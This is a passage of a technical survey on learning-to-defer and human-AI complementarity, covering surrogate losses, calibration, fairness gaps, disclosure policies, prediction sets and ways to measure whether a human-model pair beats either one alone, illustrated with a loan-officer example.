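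Counting errors directly makes training very hard, so Mozannar and Sontag use a stand-in, or surrogate, loss. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives each answer a share, and the shares add up to 1. The loss for one past case is:

−log(share of the true answer) − [log(share of "defer"), if the person was right]

The second term rewards deferral only on cases where the person was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the "defer" share is largest exactly when the optimal rule would defer.

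For example, suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying and an officer has a 70% chance of judging the application correctly. The ideal shares for "repay", "default" and "defer" are then proportional to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. Dividing each number by their total of 1.7 gives 35%, 24% and 41%, so the model defers.

The designer can also reduce the weight on the true answer when the person was right, so that training focuses on the person's mistakes. The 6.4-point gain came with that weight set to zero. With larger weights, the method only matched separate training, because a linear model couldn't fit both the person's cases and its own.

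### Estimates above 100%

In the example, the "defer" share is 41%, while the officer has a 70% chance of being right. Dividing the "defer" share by the total of the other shares recovers that chance (0.41 / 0.59 is about 0.7). This works for ideal shares, but a trained model can give "defer" any share up to 100%. A share of 60% would imply that the officer has a 150% chance of being right.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that 39.4% of the estimates of a simulated expert's accuracy exceeded 100% in a test on small photographs. After they rounded those down to 100%, the estimates still differed from the actual accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average.

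Their remedy replaces the shares with separate yes-or-no questions, one for each answer and one for whether the person is right. Each question gets its own probability between 0 and 1, so the probability for the last question directly estimates the person's accuracy. The average calibration error fell to 3.01 points, and the combined decisions were at least as accurate as before in their tests.

A model can defer correctly with badly calibrated estimates of its own accuracy and the person's, as long as the one more likely to be right on a case gets the higher estimate. But a lender that has time to review only some of the deferred applications needs to know how much the loan officer would improve the decision on each, and that requires well-calibrated probabilities.

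### Exact solutions and why they are hard

The guarantee for Mozannar and Sontag's loss assumes that the model can take any form, so it offers little assurance for linear models, which a designer might choose because they are readable or need less data. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed simple datasets on which a linear model and a linear deferral rule could together make no errors. None of the earlier methods they tried came close to finding such a pair.

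They also prove that the problem is hard in general. Even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than guessing, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the proof, the person always answers "no", so the combined answer is "yes" only when the deferral rule assigns the case to the model and the model predicts "yes". Both conditions are linear, and learning two linear conditions at once was already known to be hard.

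The proof doesn't rule out solving particular problems, and integer programming can do this for moderately sized datasets. For each past case i, let rᵢ be 1 if the rule defers it, tᵢ be 1 if the model gets it wrong, and eᵢ be 1 if the person got it wrong. The program is:

minimise Σ φᵢ + Σ rᵢeᵢ

subject to φᵢ ≥ tᵢ − rᵢ and φᵢ ≥ 0, for every case i

φᵢ is 1 only if the model is wrong and keeps the case, so the program counts actual errors. Further constraints tie tᵢ and rᵢ to the linear formulas. A designer can cap the share of deferred cases at β by adding Σ rᵢ ≤ βn, where n is the number of cases, or require equal error rates in two groups. As with the integer program for rule sets, the solver becomes slow on large datasets.

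For larger problems, Mozannar and colleagues propose another surrogate loss. When the person was right, it adds the shares of "defer" and the true answer before taking the logarithm, so the model can choose either without penalty. If the true answer has a share of 10% and "defer" has 90%, Mozannar and Sontag's loss is 2.41. Its lowest possible value is 1.39, when each has 50%. The new loss is 0 in both cases.

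On one simulated dataset, where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the integer program reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the best earlier method 21.4%. The new loss had a less clear advantage on real data, where it was competitive with the best earlier methods. A model trained this way may also do badly on the cases it defers, which would make it a poor substitute when the officer is ill.

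### Several people, limited time and few records

With several officers, a designer can add a "defer" class for each one, but this creates a new problem for Mozannar and Sontag's loss. If ten officers each have an 80% chance of being right, the ideal proportions add up to 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9, so even an answer that is certain to be correct gets a share of only 1/9. Training then only weakly pushes the model to predict the answer itself.

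The earlier losses for several experts also don't guarantee finding an error-free combination when one exists. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) identifies this weakness and develops losses that do provide the guarantee. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) looks for alternatives to the extra classes, so researchers haven't settled on a standard loss.

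Limited time makes the choice of officer harder, because the best officer for a case may be more useful on another. Suppose 100 farms and 100 shops apply, and each of two officers can take 100 applications. Officer A is right on 90% of farms and 85% of shops, and officer B is right on 85% of farms and 60% of shops. Giving A the farms and B the shops yields 150 correct decisions, while the reverse yields 170. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) deals with such assignments, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with congested experts.

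All these methods need past cases with both the true outcome and the person's own decision, which few organisations have in large numbers. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to manage with fewer, using 5,000 photographs with human answers and 50,000 without. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when people would be wrong, then used its predictions in place of the missing human data for the rest. The combined accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% when they trained the two parts separately. People alone were right on 95.2%, so separate training was no better than leaving every photograph to them.

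A new officer has no record of past decisions. Some methods adapt the deferral rule to a new person from a few examples of their decisions, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to reduce the human labelling this requires.

### Confident errors that never reach a person

In the worked example, the combined decisions contain 130 errors, 70 of them among the 800 applications that no officer saw. An officer might have recognised some of these errors from a conversation with the applicant, but nothing in the model's output indicated that these applications needed review.

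The proportion can be much higher when the model defers rarely. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used a model to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. It was right on 97.8% of those it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred. This works out at about 3,300 errors that no person would see and about 550 that a person could correct.

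The researchers estimated that deferring so few images would cut the time people spent on them from 302 hours a month to at most 3. Missing a gazelle does little harm, but a lender or hospital might find the same trade-off between errors and time unacceptable.

Deferring more cases sends more of the model's errors to a person, but the errors it is most confident about are deferred last. A lender can estimate how many errors remain by having officers review a random sample of the applications that aren't deferred. In the worked example, a sample of 80 would contain about 7 of the 70 errors. Correcting those 7 wouldn't improve accuracy much, but finding them would show that the model's confidence is sometimes misplaced.

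### People who do worse on deferred cases

Bondi and colleagues chose their deferral rule using labels from volunteers, who were individually right on about 96% of the images. They then asked 198 new people to judge 80 deferred images each. When they knew nothing about the model's answer or the deferral, these participants were right 58.4% of the time. The model would have been right on exactly half, because the researchers selected the images that way.

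The images the model got wrong were also hard for people. Participants who didn't see the model's answer were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. An officer's average accuracy over all past cases can therefore greatly overstate the gain from deferral.

Telling people that the model had deferred an image raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, though they didn't test this explanation. Showing the model's answer lowered accuracy on average. The effects were a few percentage points, enough to matter in the worked example.

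Deferral itself also affects how clinicians decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding uncertain predictions reduced the overall harm from over-reliance on the AI, but clinicians missed more conditions.

The mix of deferred cases can matter too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, those included 38% to 48% of the rarer class. Models are often less confident about kinds of cases that were rare in their training data.

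Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people classify 150 deferred photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the photographs, but only 62% when they made up nine-tenths. Accuracy on the galaxies that were not smooth also fell when those made up nine-tenths. Average accuracy was 75% with an even mix and about 65% with either uneven mix.

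The mix had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, only on which class people got wrong, probably because people did better on the rare class and worse on the common one. But when 90% of the cases belong to the common class, this leads to more errors overall.

Participants may have expected an even mix and doubted themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. The training could have encouraged this expectation, because it showed six examples of each class. Earlier studies of airport screening and mammography found the opposite problem, with people missing rare targets, so a designer can't assume which class people will judge less accurately. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

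A safer approach is to trial the deferral rule and measure officers' accuracy on the cases it sends them, with the same notice they will get in practice. If the officers are right on 62% of those cases instead of 70%, the lender can find out before it relies on the extra 2 points.

### Skill that drifts during the day

Even a careful trial gives only an average, but people's accuracy varies over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

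Mou and colleagues' method decides whether to defer each case to a person based on the case, the point in the session, and whether the person was right on earlier deferred cases. They tested it on small photographs, using simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Combined accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the largest gain, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, but the smallest was no longer statistically significant.

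Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of accuracy over a session. Removing all feedback about the person's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, which is encouraging for lenders, whose feedback arrives late. Feedback mattered more when a person's accuracy departed from the usual pattern.

In this method, drift depends on time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead makes it depend on how many cases the person has already handled, so each deferral affects the person's accuracy on later ones. Its simulated people get more accurate as they warm up and less accurate as they tire. This second method learns when to save the person's effort for later cases, and keeps the total workload between a lower and an upper limit. When the model kept the same share of cases, it was more accurate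 than methods that assume constant skill, but these tests used only simulated people.

If a model stops deferring to a tired officer, it stops getting evidence of whether the officer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to the officer to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a related setting, where the available experts change over time and the system learns only from the choices it makes. Records of each officer's errors could also be used to monitor staff, so Mou and colleagues recommend using them only for deferral.

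### Wider gaps between groups

A model that defers its least confident cases should be more accurate on those it keeps. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this was true on average in all five datasets they tested, but not for every group. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst-served group fell as the model kept fewer cases. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

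This happens because confident errors are concentrated in the worst group. In one dataset, the task is to detect fluid around the lung from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then confidently clears patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to need a diagnosis.

These results cover only the cases the model keeps. Applicants care about the final decisions, which also depend on the person who handles the deferred cases. In this invented example, the officer is right on 70% of the deferred cases in each group.

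| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications** | 100 | 100 |
| **Model right without deferral** | 88 | 62 |
| **Kept by the model** | 80 | 60 |
| **Right among those kept** | 76 (95%) | 36 (60%) |
| **Right after the officer decides the rest** | 90 | 64 |

Among the kept applications, the gap grows from 26 points to 35, and the model is less accurate for group B. Once the officer has decided the deferred applications, both groups are 2 points better off than without deferral, and the gap is back to 26 points. If the officer were less accurate for group B, the gap would be wider.

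Mozannar and Sontag give a case where deferral widened the gap between groups. They trained a model to detect hateful or offensive tweets and paired it with a simulated person who was equally accurate for all authors. The model wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. The person's gap was 3 points. Letting whichever of the two was more confident decide produced a gap of 44.9 points. Training with their own loss did not reduce the gap significantly.

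Jones and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to be about equally accurate in every group before it defers anything. Deferral then improved accuracy for every group and left much smaller gaps between groups. The method requires group labels during training, and it doesn't address bias in the person's decisions.

Madras and colleagues add a fairness penalty to the model's training loss. The penalty measures how far the final decisions depart from equalised odds by averaging the gaps between groups in their rates of missed positives and false alarms. The model can then compensate for a biased person by deferring less often, or at different rates for different groups. In their tests, this method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection learning with the same penalty.

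The penalty acts on the decisions that applicants receive, so it fits the problem better than equalising the model alone. However, one version sets separate confidence thresholds for each group, which the law may forbid in lending. The simulated people in these tests also had a fixed bias that the model could learn from plentiful records. A lender with few past decisions by each officer may not be able to estimate an officer's bias well enough to correct for it.

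## Choosing what the person is shown

A deferral rule determines which applications reach the officer, but the lender must also decide how much of the model's assessment the officer sees. It could show the exact probability (full disclosure), a rough category such as "likely to repay" (partial disclosure), or nothing (no disclosure). *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) gives a method for jointly choosing which cases to automate and how much to disclose.

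### A curve for the person's accuracy

The method depends on V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated model probability of x. The model alone picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). As in learned deferral, the designer assigns each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right, automating cases where V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x) and giving people the rest.

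If someone combined the model's probability perfectly with their own information, their accuracy would never fall below max(x, 1 − x), because they could always copy the model. Automation therefore improves accuracy only if people use the probability poorly.

The shape of V determines how much to disclose. If V is convex (it curves upwards), people do better when they see the exact figure for each case than when they see an average. Suppose the model gives half the cases 24% and the other half 81%. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people were right on an estimated 73% of cases at the first figure and 79% at the second, an average of 76%. If they saw the average of the two figures, 52.5%, for every case, they would be right on only about 63%. Where V curves downwards, vaguer information can work better. This could happen if a confident figure made people stop looking for evidence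 of their own.

To predict the results of untried policies, the method assumes that V does not depend on the disclosure policy. People who see 70% must be equally accurate whether the model gave all those cases 70%, or gave half of them 50% and half 90%. They can be biased or lazy, as long as their bias or laziness depends only on the figure they see.

The assumption fails if people have much the same information as the model. In the extreme case, a person has exactly the same information. If the model predicts a probability of 50% for every case, neither does better than chance. If it predicts 0% for half the cases and 100% for the others, the average is still 50%, but the person is always right.

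### Five policies for checking facts

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, of which 65.4% were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, then a leading model, which had no web access.

People were right on 73.5% of the statements and the model alone on 73.3%, but they did better on different statements. When the model gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave one below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following the model. The estimated V was close to convex, so the best policy was to automate the cases below 33% or above 69% and show people the model's exact probability on the rest.

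In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new people, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides confident cases | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model decides confident cases | Average for the remaining cases (57%) | 74.8% | 74.7% |
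| People decide everything | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three figures (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy achieved complementarity, since it beat both the model alone and people without the model's help. Giving advice on every statement did not achieve it, because people shown the exact probability were about a percentage point less accurate than the model. The differences are all small, partly because the task was hard. Answering "true" every time would have been right on 65.4% of statements.

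Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy, but the policies are so close in accuracy that errors of that size matter. When people decided everything, the predicted gain from showing them the exact probability was 6.2 points, and the measured gain was 3.5. Agarwal and colleagues think that statements the model is confident about are also easier for people, which would violate their assumption.

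The three-figure policy gives better evidence for the method. When people saw 24%, their predicted accuracy was 73%, and they were right on 73% of statements. When they saw 81%, their predicted accuracy was 79%, and they were right on 78%. Learned deferral typically uses people's accuracy without advice, which would have given predictions of 61% and 74% for the same statements.

### Why the advice added so little

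When the model decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its exact probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. V is nearly flat between 33% and 69%, so knowing where in this range a statement falls hardly helps. Advice is most informative when the model is confident, and people did worse than the model on those cases.

The main reason is that people gave too much weight to their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this from the probabilities people reported with and without advice, in an analysis they had not planned. In a simple version of their model, a person raises the odds from their own evidence and the odds from the AI each to a power, then multiplies the results. Both powers should be 1 if the two sources are independent. The estimates were 1.6 for people's own evidence and 0.8 for the AI.

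For example, suppose half of all statements are true. For one statement, a person's own search suggests a 70% chance that it is true, and the AI gives it 25%. The correct combined odds are (70/30) × (25/75) = 0.78, or a 44% chance. With the estimated powers, the person arrives at 62% and gives the wrong answer.

Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their response to the AI would raise it by 0.1 points. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern, with powers of 0.87 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI, so a lender can't assume it knows which mistake its officers make. The lender could exaggerate the model's probabilities to offset overconfidence, but officers might learn to discount them.

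People also put in less effort when the model was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. But the estimated effect on the quality of their own evidence was small and mostly limited to statements the model rated as probably false.

### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

Agarwal and colleagues then kept the same V and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which could search the web. The figures are calculations for 5,000 of the statements.

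| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **Model alone** | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| **People decide everything, with the exact probability** | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| **Best policy** | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| **Share of statements left to people** | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people still decide roughly one in seven statements, but this improves accuracy by less than half a point. Having people make every final decision would lower it by more than 3 points.

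Even the remaining gain may be an overestimate. The calculation assumes that people are as accurate on statements GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain about as on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. But a statement that is still uncertain after the model has searched the web is probably hard for people with a search engine too. The model's true accuracy may also be higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels. Loan officers may keep a larger role because they have information that isn't in the file.

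### Making people choose from a short list

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving people a list of likely answers, called a prediction set, and making them choose from it, so that they don't have to judge when to trust the model.

Conformal prediction lets the designer control how often the list contains the right answer. If the target is 90% of photographs, the designer takes labelled photographs that the model hasn't trained on and finds the score that the right category reaches on 90% of them. Suppose this is 8%. The list for a new photograph then includes every category that scores at least 8%. If the model gives "dog" 55%, "cat" 30%, "bear" 10% and everything else less than 8%, the person must choose one of those three. A higher target makes the lists longer and the choice harder, but with a lower one the lists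 leave out the right answer more often.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested such lists on 2,751 people, who classified noisy photographs into 16 categories. People alone were right on 76.0% and the model on 84.8%. Some had to choose from the list, while others could also pick a category outside it. The first group was more accurate at every useful list length. People in the second group found a right answer outside the list less often than they missed one inside it. This only partly explains the result, because the first group also missed right answers inside the list.

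*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a wildfire-fighting game. Some could choose only actions that an AI player rated nearly as highly as its own top choice. They scored about 30% higher than people playing without help and over 2% higher than the AI alone, so the restriction achieved complementarity.

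For a yes-or-no loan decision, a list can contain either one answer, in which case the model has in effect made the decision, or both, in which case the officer gets no advice. This amounts to deferral without disclosure, like the second policy in the fact-checking experiment. Lists offer something new only when there are at least three possible answers, as in many diagnoses.

### When the list leaves out the right answer

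The list that leads to the most accurate choices doesn't always include the model's top answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, restated here as a diagnosis. A patient has a 40% chance of having disease A, a 35% chance of B and a 25% chance of C. If the patient has A, the doctor can't tell which disease it is and picks each one a third of the time. The doctor never confuses B with C, but mistakes each of them for A 40% of the time.

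With all three diseases on the list, the doctor is right about 49% of patients. If the list leaves out A, the doctor is right about everyone with B or C, which is 60% of patients. Conformal prediction can't produce this list because it always adds the most likely disease, A, first. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method finds it efficiently in every case. Their faster method uses a record of which answers a person tends to confuse.

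Out of every 100 patients, the shorter list helps 24 whom the doctor would have misdiagnosed and harms 13 with disease A whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call the harm to these 13 counterfactual harm. A designer can estimate it from past decisions that people made without a list, by counting the cases where the person was right but the list would have excluded their answer. This assumes that shortening a list never makes a person miss a right answer that is still on it, and no experiment can fully verify that assumption.

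To keep the expected share of harmed cases below a limit α, the designer makes the lists long enough that:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of past cases and k is the number of those cases the lists would have harmed. With 199 past cases and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 9. In tests on the noisy photographs, any restriction caused some harm, and a limit of 1% ruled out the most accurate lists.

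A limit on average harm doesn't prevent the harm from falling mostly on one group. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found in experiments that giving people lists can widen the gaps between groups. Making the lists equally likely to contain the right answer for every group widened the gaps further, perhaps because groups for which the model is less accurate then get longer lists. Equalising list length led to smaller gaps.

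### Adjusting probabilities to the person's confidence

A designer can also keep showing a probability but adjust it for how confident the person already is. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a calibrated probability can mislead even a rational person, because it is correct only on average over cases where the person is confident and cases where they are doubtful. This invented example shows how many applicants repaid.

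| | Model says 40% | Model says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer doubtful** | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| **Officer confident** | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| **All applicants** | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and applicants repay more often when the officer is confident. But to make the most correct decisions, a confident officer would have to approve applicants with a 40% predicted chance of repaying and refuse those with a 60% chance, which no sensible officer would do. An officer who is never less willing to approve when the predicted chance is higher can make at most 140 correct decisions out of 200, while the best possible number is 150.

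Calibrating the model separately for each level of the officer's confidence fixes this. Where the model showed 40%, a confident officer would now see 70% and a doubtful one 10%. Where it showed 60%, they would see 40% and 80%. Approving everyone above 50% then gives all 150 correct decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call probabilities human-aligned if the chance of a positive outcome never falls as the model's probability and the person's confidence rise. They prove that a rational person can then make optimal decisions. However, the system has to learn the person's confidence before it shows them a probability.

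Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also examined existing data on four tasks. People advised by the model outperformed it only at recognising American cities, the task with the best alignment. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the cause.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) analyses data from 703 people who played a card game. Players saw some of the cards in a pile, guessed the colour of a card drawn from it, and could change their guess after seeing an AI's probability. When their first guess was not the best one, players shown well-aligned probabilities switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those shown poorly aligned ones. But the researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw, so the groups also differed in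 how misleading those cards were.

A fairer comparison kept the cards the same and adjusted only the AI's probabilities. This raised the share of best final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong for players whose first guess was already the best one and weak for the others. The adjustment removed less than half of the worst misalignment, so a better one might help more. In the fact-checking experiment, though, there was little room for improvement. A formula that combined people's reported probabilities with the model's was right on 75.3% of statements, compared with 74.9% for the best policy Agarwal and colleagues tested.

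## Measuring whether the pair beats either alone

In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was right on 74.9% of statements and the model alone on 73.3%. To judge such a small gain, researchers need a test for complementarity and a way to find the gain's source. The pair passes the usual test if its average loss is lower than both the person's and the model's on the same cases. Complementary team performance is scored 1 if the pair passes and 0 if it doesn't. Calculating it requires decisions from the person alone, the model alone and the two together, as well as the true outcomes, which a lender sees only for the loans it makes.

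### What a yes-or-no score hides

In the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, 101 people priced 15 houses, first alone and then with the model's estimate. About half of them saw photographs, which the model didn't have.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| **Model alone** | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| **People with the model** | $160,095 | $148,009 |
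| **Gain over the model** | $2,985 | $15,071 |

Both columns score 1, although the gain was five times as large with the photograph, and the gain without it could easily be chance.

The score also ignores what the gain cost. Ferrario and colleagues propose reporting the size of the gain and then subtracting the cost of the interaction:

net gain = min{L(person), L(model)} − L(pair) − λ × cost

λ is the smallest improvement an institution will accept per unit of cost. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, an officer who overrode 100 recommendations, 70 of them rightly, made 40 fewer errors than the model alone. If each applicant takes half an hour, the officer spends 500 hours, or 12.5 hours per avoided error. A lender that requires at least one avoided error for every 20 hours has a net gain of 40 − 25 = 15. A lender that requires at least one for every 10 hours has a net loss, since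 40 − 50 = −10. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that a hospital might set a high λ because it treats the interaction as expensive. But an avoided error is worth more in a hospital, which is a reason to set λ low.

A pair can pass the test and still perform badly. If an officer and a model are each right on 40% of yes-or-no cases alone and on 45% together, the score is 1, even though random guessing would be right on about 50%.

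Human-AI pairs can also beat both the model and unaided people on average when no individual gains. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) discusses this problem in a study of people managing stock with a language model's support. Suppose a model scores 70, and two people score 50 and 80 alone. When given the model's help, the first person copies it and scores 70, while the second ignores it and still scores 80. Their average with help is 75, above both the model's 70 and their unaided average of 65, yet neither person beat the higher of their own unaided score and the model's. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without help in identical conditions, so the paper calculates a lower bound on the share of people who gained.

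Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes a stricter benchmark, which takes the smaller of the person's and the model's losses on each case before averaging. Suppose the person's errors on two houses are 0 and 4, the model's are 4 and 0, and the pair's are 1 and 1. The pair passes the usual test because its average error is 1, while the person and the model each average 2. It fails the stricter test because the smaller error on each house is 0, so the benchmark is also 0.

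Ferrario proves that a pair cannot pass the stricter test if its final answer is always one of the two original answers. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, the benchmark for that test is the oracle ceiling. This ceiling is useful for measuring how much the pair could still gain, but it is a poor pass mark for such decisions.

### Where the gain comes from

Hemmer and colleagues divide the possible gain into two parts. Inherent potential exists before the person and the model interact, and comes from cases where whichever is less accurate overall has the better answer. Collaborative potential is the error that would remain even if the pair always picked the better of the two answers, so removing it requires an answer that neither gave alone.

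In the loan example, the model is more accurate than the officer and makes 250 errors. The inherent potential is the 120 of those cases that the officer gets right, and the collaborative potential is the 130 that both get wrong.

The researchers divide the actual gain in the same way. The officer's 70 good overrides count as an inherent gain of 70. The 30 bad ones count as a collaborative effect of −30, because the interaction produced errors that the model alone would not have made. The total gain is 40. The collaborative effect covers both new right answers and right answers that the pair discarded, so it can be negative even when the pair finds some new right answers.

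In the house-price task, the photograph raised the inherent potential from $42,995 to $61,970, and people captured 45% of that potential, compared with 34% without the photograph. The collaborative effect was about −$12,000 in both groups. The photograph therefore gave people more to contribute and helped them choose when to contribute it.

In a second experiment, 144 people classified 15 noisy photographs with the help of one of two models. The researchers had trained one model to do well on photographs that people find hard; the other was an ordinary model. Each model was wrong on 4 of the 15, and people alone were wrong on about 30%. People's error rate fell to 14.6% with the specially trained model and 24.7% with the ordinary one. The inherent potential was 24.8% of the photographs with the specially trained model, and people captured 89% of it. With the ordinary model it was 6.4%, and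 people captured 58%.

The researchers picked 15 photographs on which this model and the ordinary one were equally accurate, which makes this model look better than it was. On the full test set, it was wrong on 33.75% of photographs, compared with 26.66% for the ordinary model. The experiment shows that people can exploit a model whose errors differ from theirs, but it doesn't show that training such a model is worth the loss in accuracy.

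### Two rates of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure how well people choose between their own answer and the model's. The person answers first, sees the advice, and then answers again. Only cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and one of them is right, count towards these two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases on which the person switches to the model's answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the model right.
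- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases on which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right and the model wrong.

In the loan example, the officer was wrong and the model right on 150 applications. The officer accepted the model's recommendation on 120 of these and wrongly overrode it on the other 30, so relative AI reliance is 120/150 = 80%. The officer was right and the model wrong on a different 120 applications. The officer rightly overrode the model on 70 of these, so relative self-reliance is 70/120 = 58%.

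The two rates determine complementarity once the opportunity and risk are known. If people change nothing when they agree with the model, the pair beats the model when:

opportunity × relative self-reliance > risk × (1 − relative AI reliance)

Here this is 12% × 58% = 7%, against 15% × 20% = 3%, so the gain is 4 points. For the pair to beat the officer alone as well, the corrections the officer accepts must outnumber the right answers they give up.

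Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were real or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the model highlighted the words behind its answer, the rates were 39% and 69%. The rise in AI reliance was borderline significant, and the fall in self-reliance was not significant. In the loan example, an officer with the explanation group's rates would make about 742 correct decisions, more than the officer's 720 alone but fewer than the model's 750. Because the method requires people to answer before seeing the advice, the rates may differ for people who see it immediately.

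### How different the errors must be

These rates describe what people do with two answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked how much could be gained if a computer combined the answers instead. They used 4,800 noisy photographs with classifications and confidence ratings from people and several image-recognition models.

In their statistical model, each classifier gives every possible label a score. Let h be the person's strength, meaning how far the right label's score stands out from the others relative to the noise, and let m be the machine's. Let ρ be the correlation between their scores, which is high if they tend to be misled by the same photographs. If both have the same amount of noise, the strength r of the best combination is given by:

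r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

The proof shows that a pair's accuracy depends only on r and rises with it, so the pair with the higher r is more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in an unusual sense, to mean that a person and a machine together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. A typical set of correlations in their data was 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people, and 0.71 between two machines. If every person and machine has a strength of 1, r² is 1.50 for the mixed pair, 1.23 for two people and 1.17 for two machines. If the person is only half as strong as the machine, the mixed pair's r² falls to 1.03, below the 1.17 for two machines. For the mixed pair to beat two machines with these correlations, the person must be at least about 72% as strong as the machine.

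For a lender with one officer and one model, the comparison with each of them alone matters more. Rearranging the formula gives r² − m² = (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²), which is never negative, so the best combination is never worse than the machine alone or, by the same argument, the person alone. Even the person with half the machine's strength raises r² from 1.00 to 1.03. A much weaker partner who makes different errors can therefore still help, though the gain may be too small to justify paying for the partner's time.

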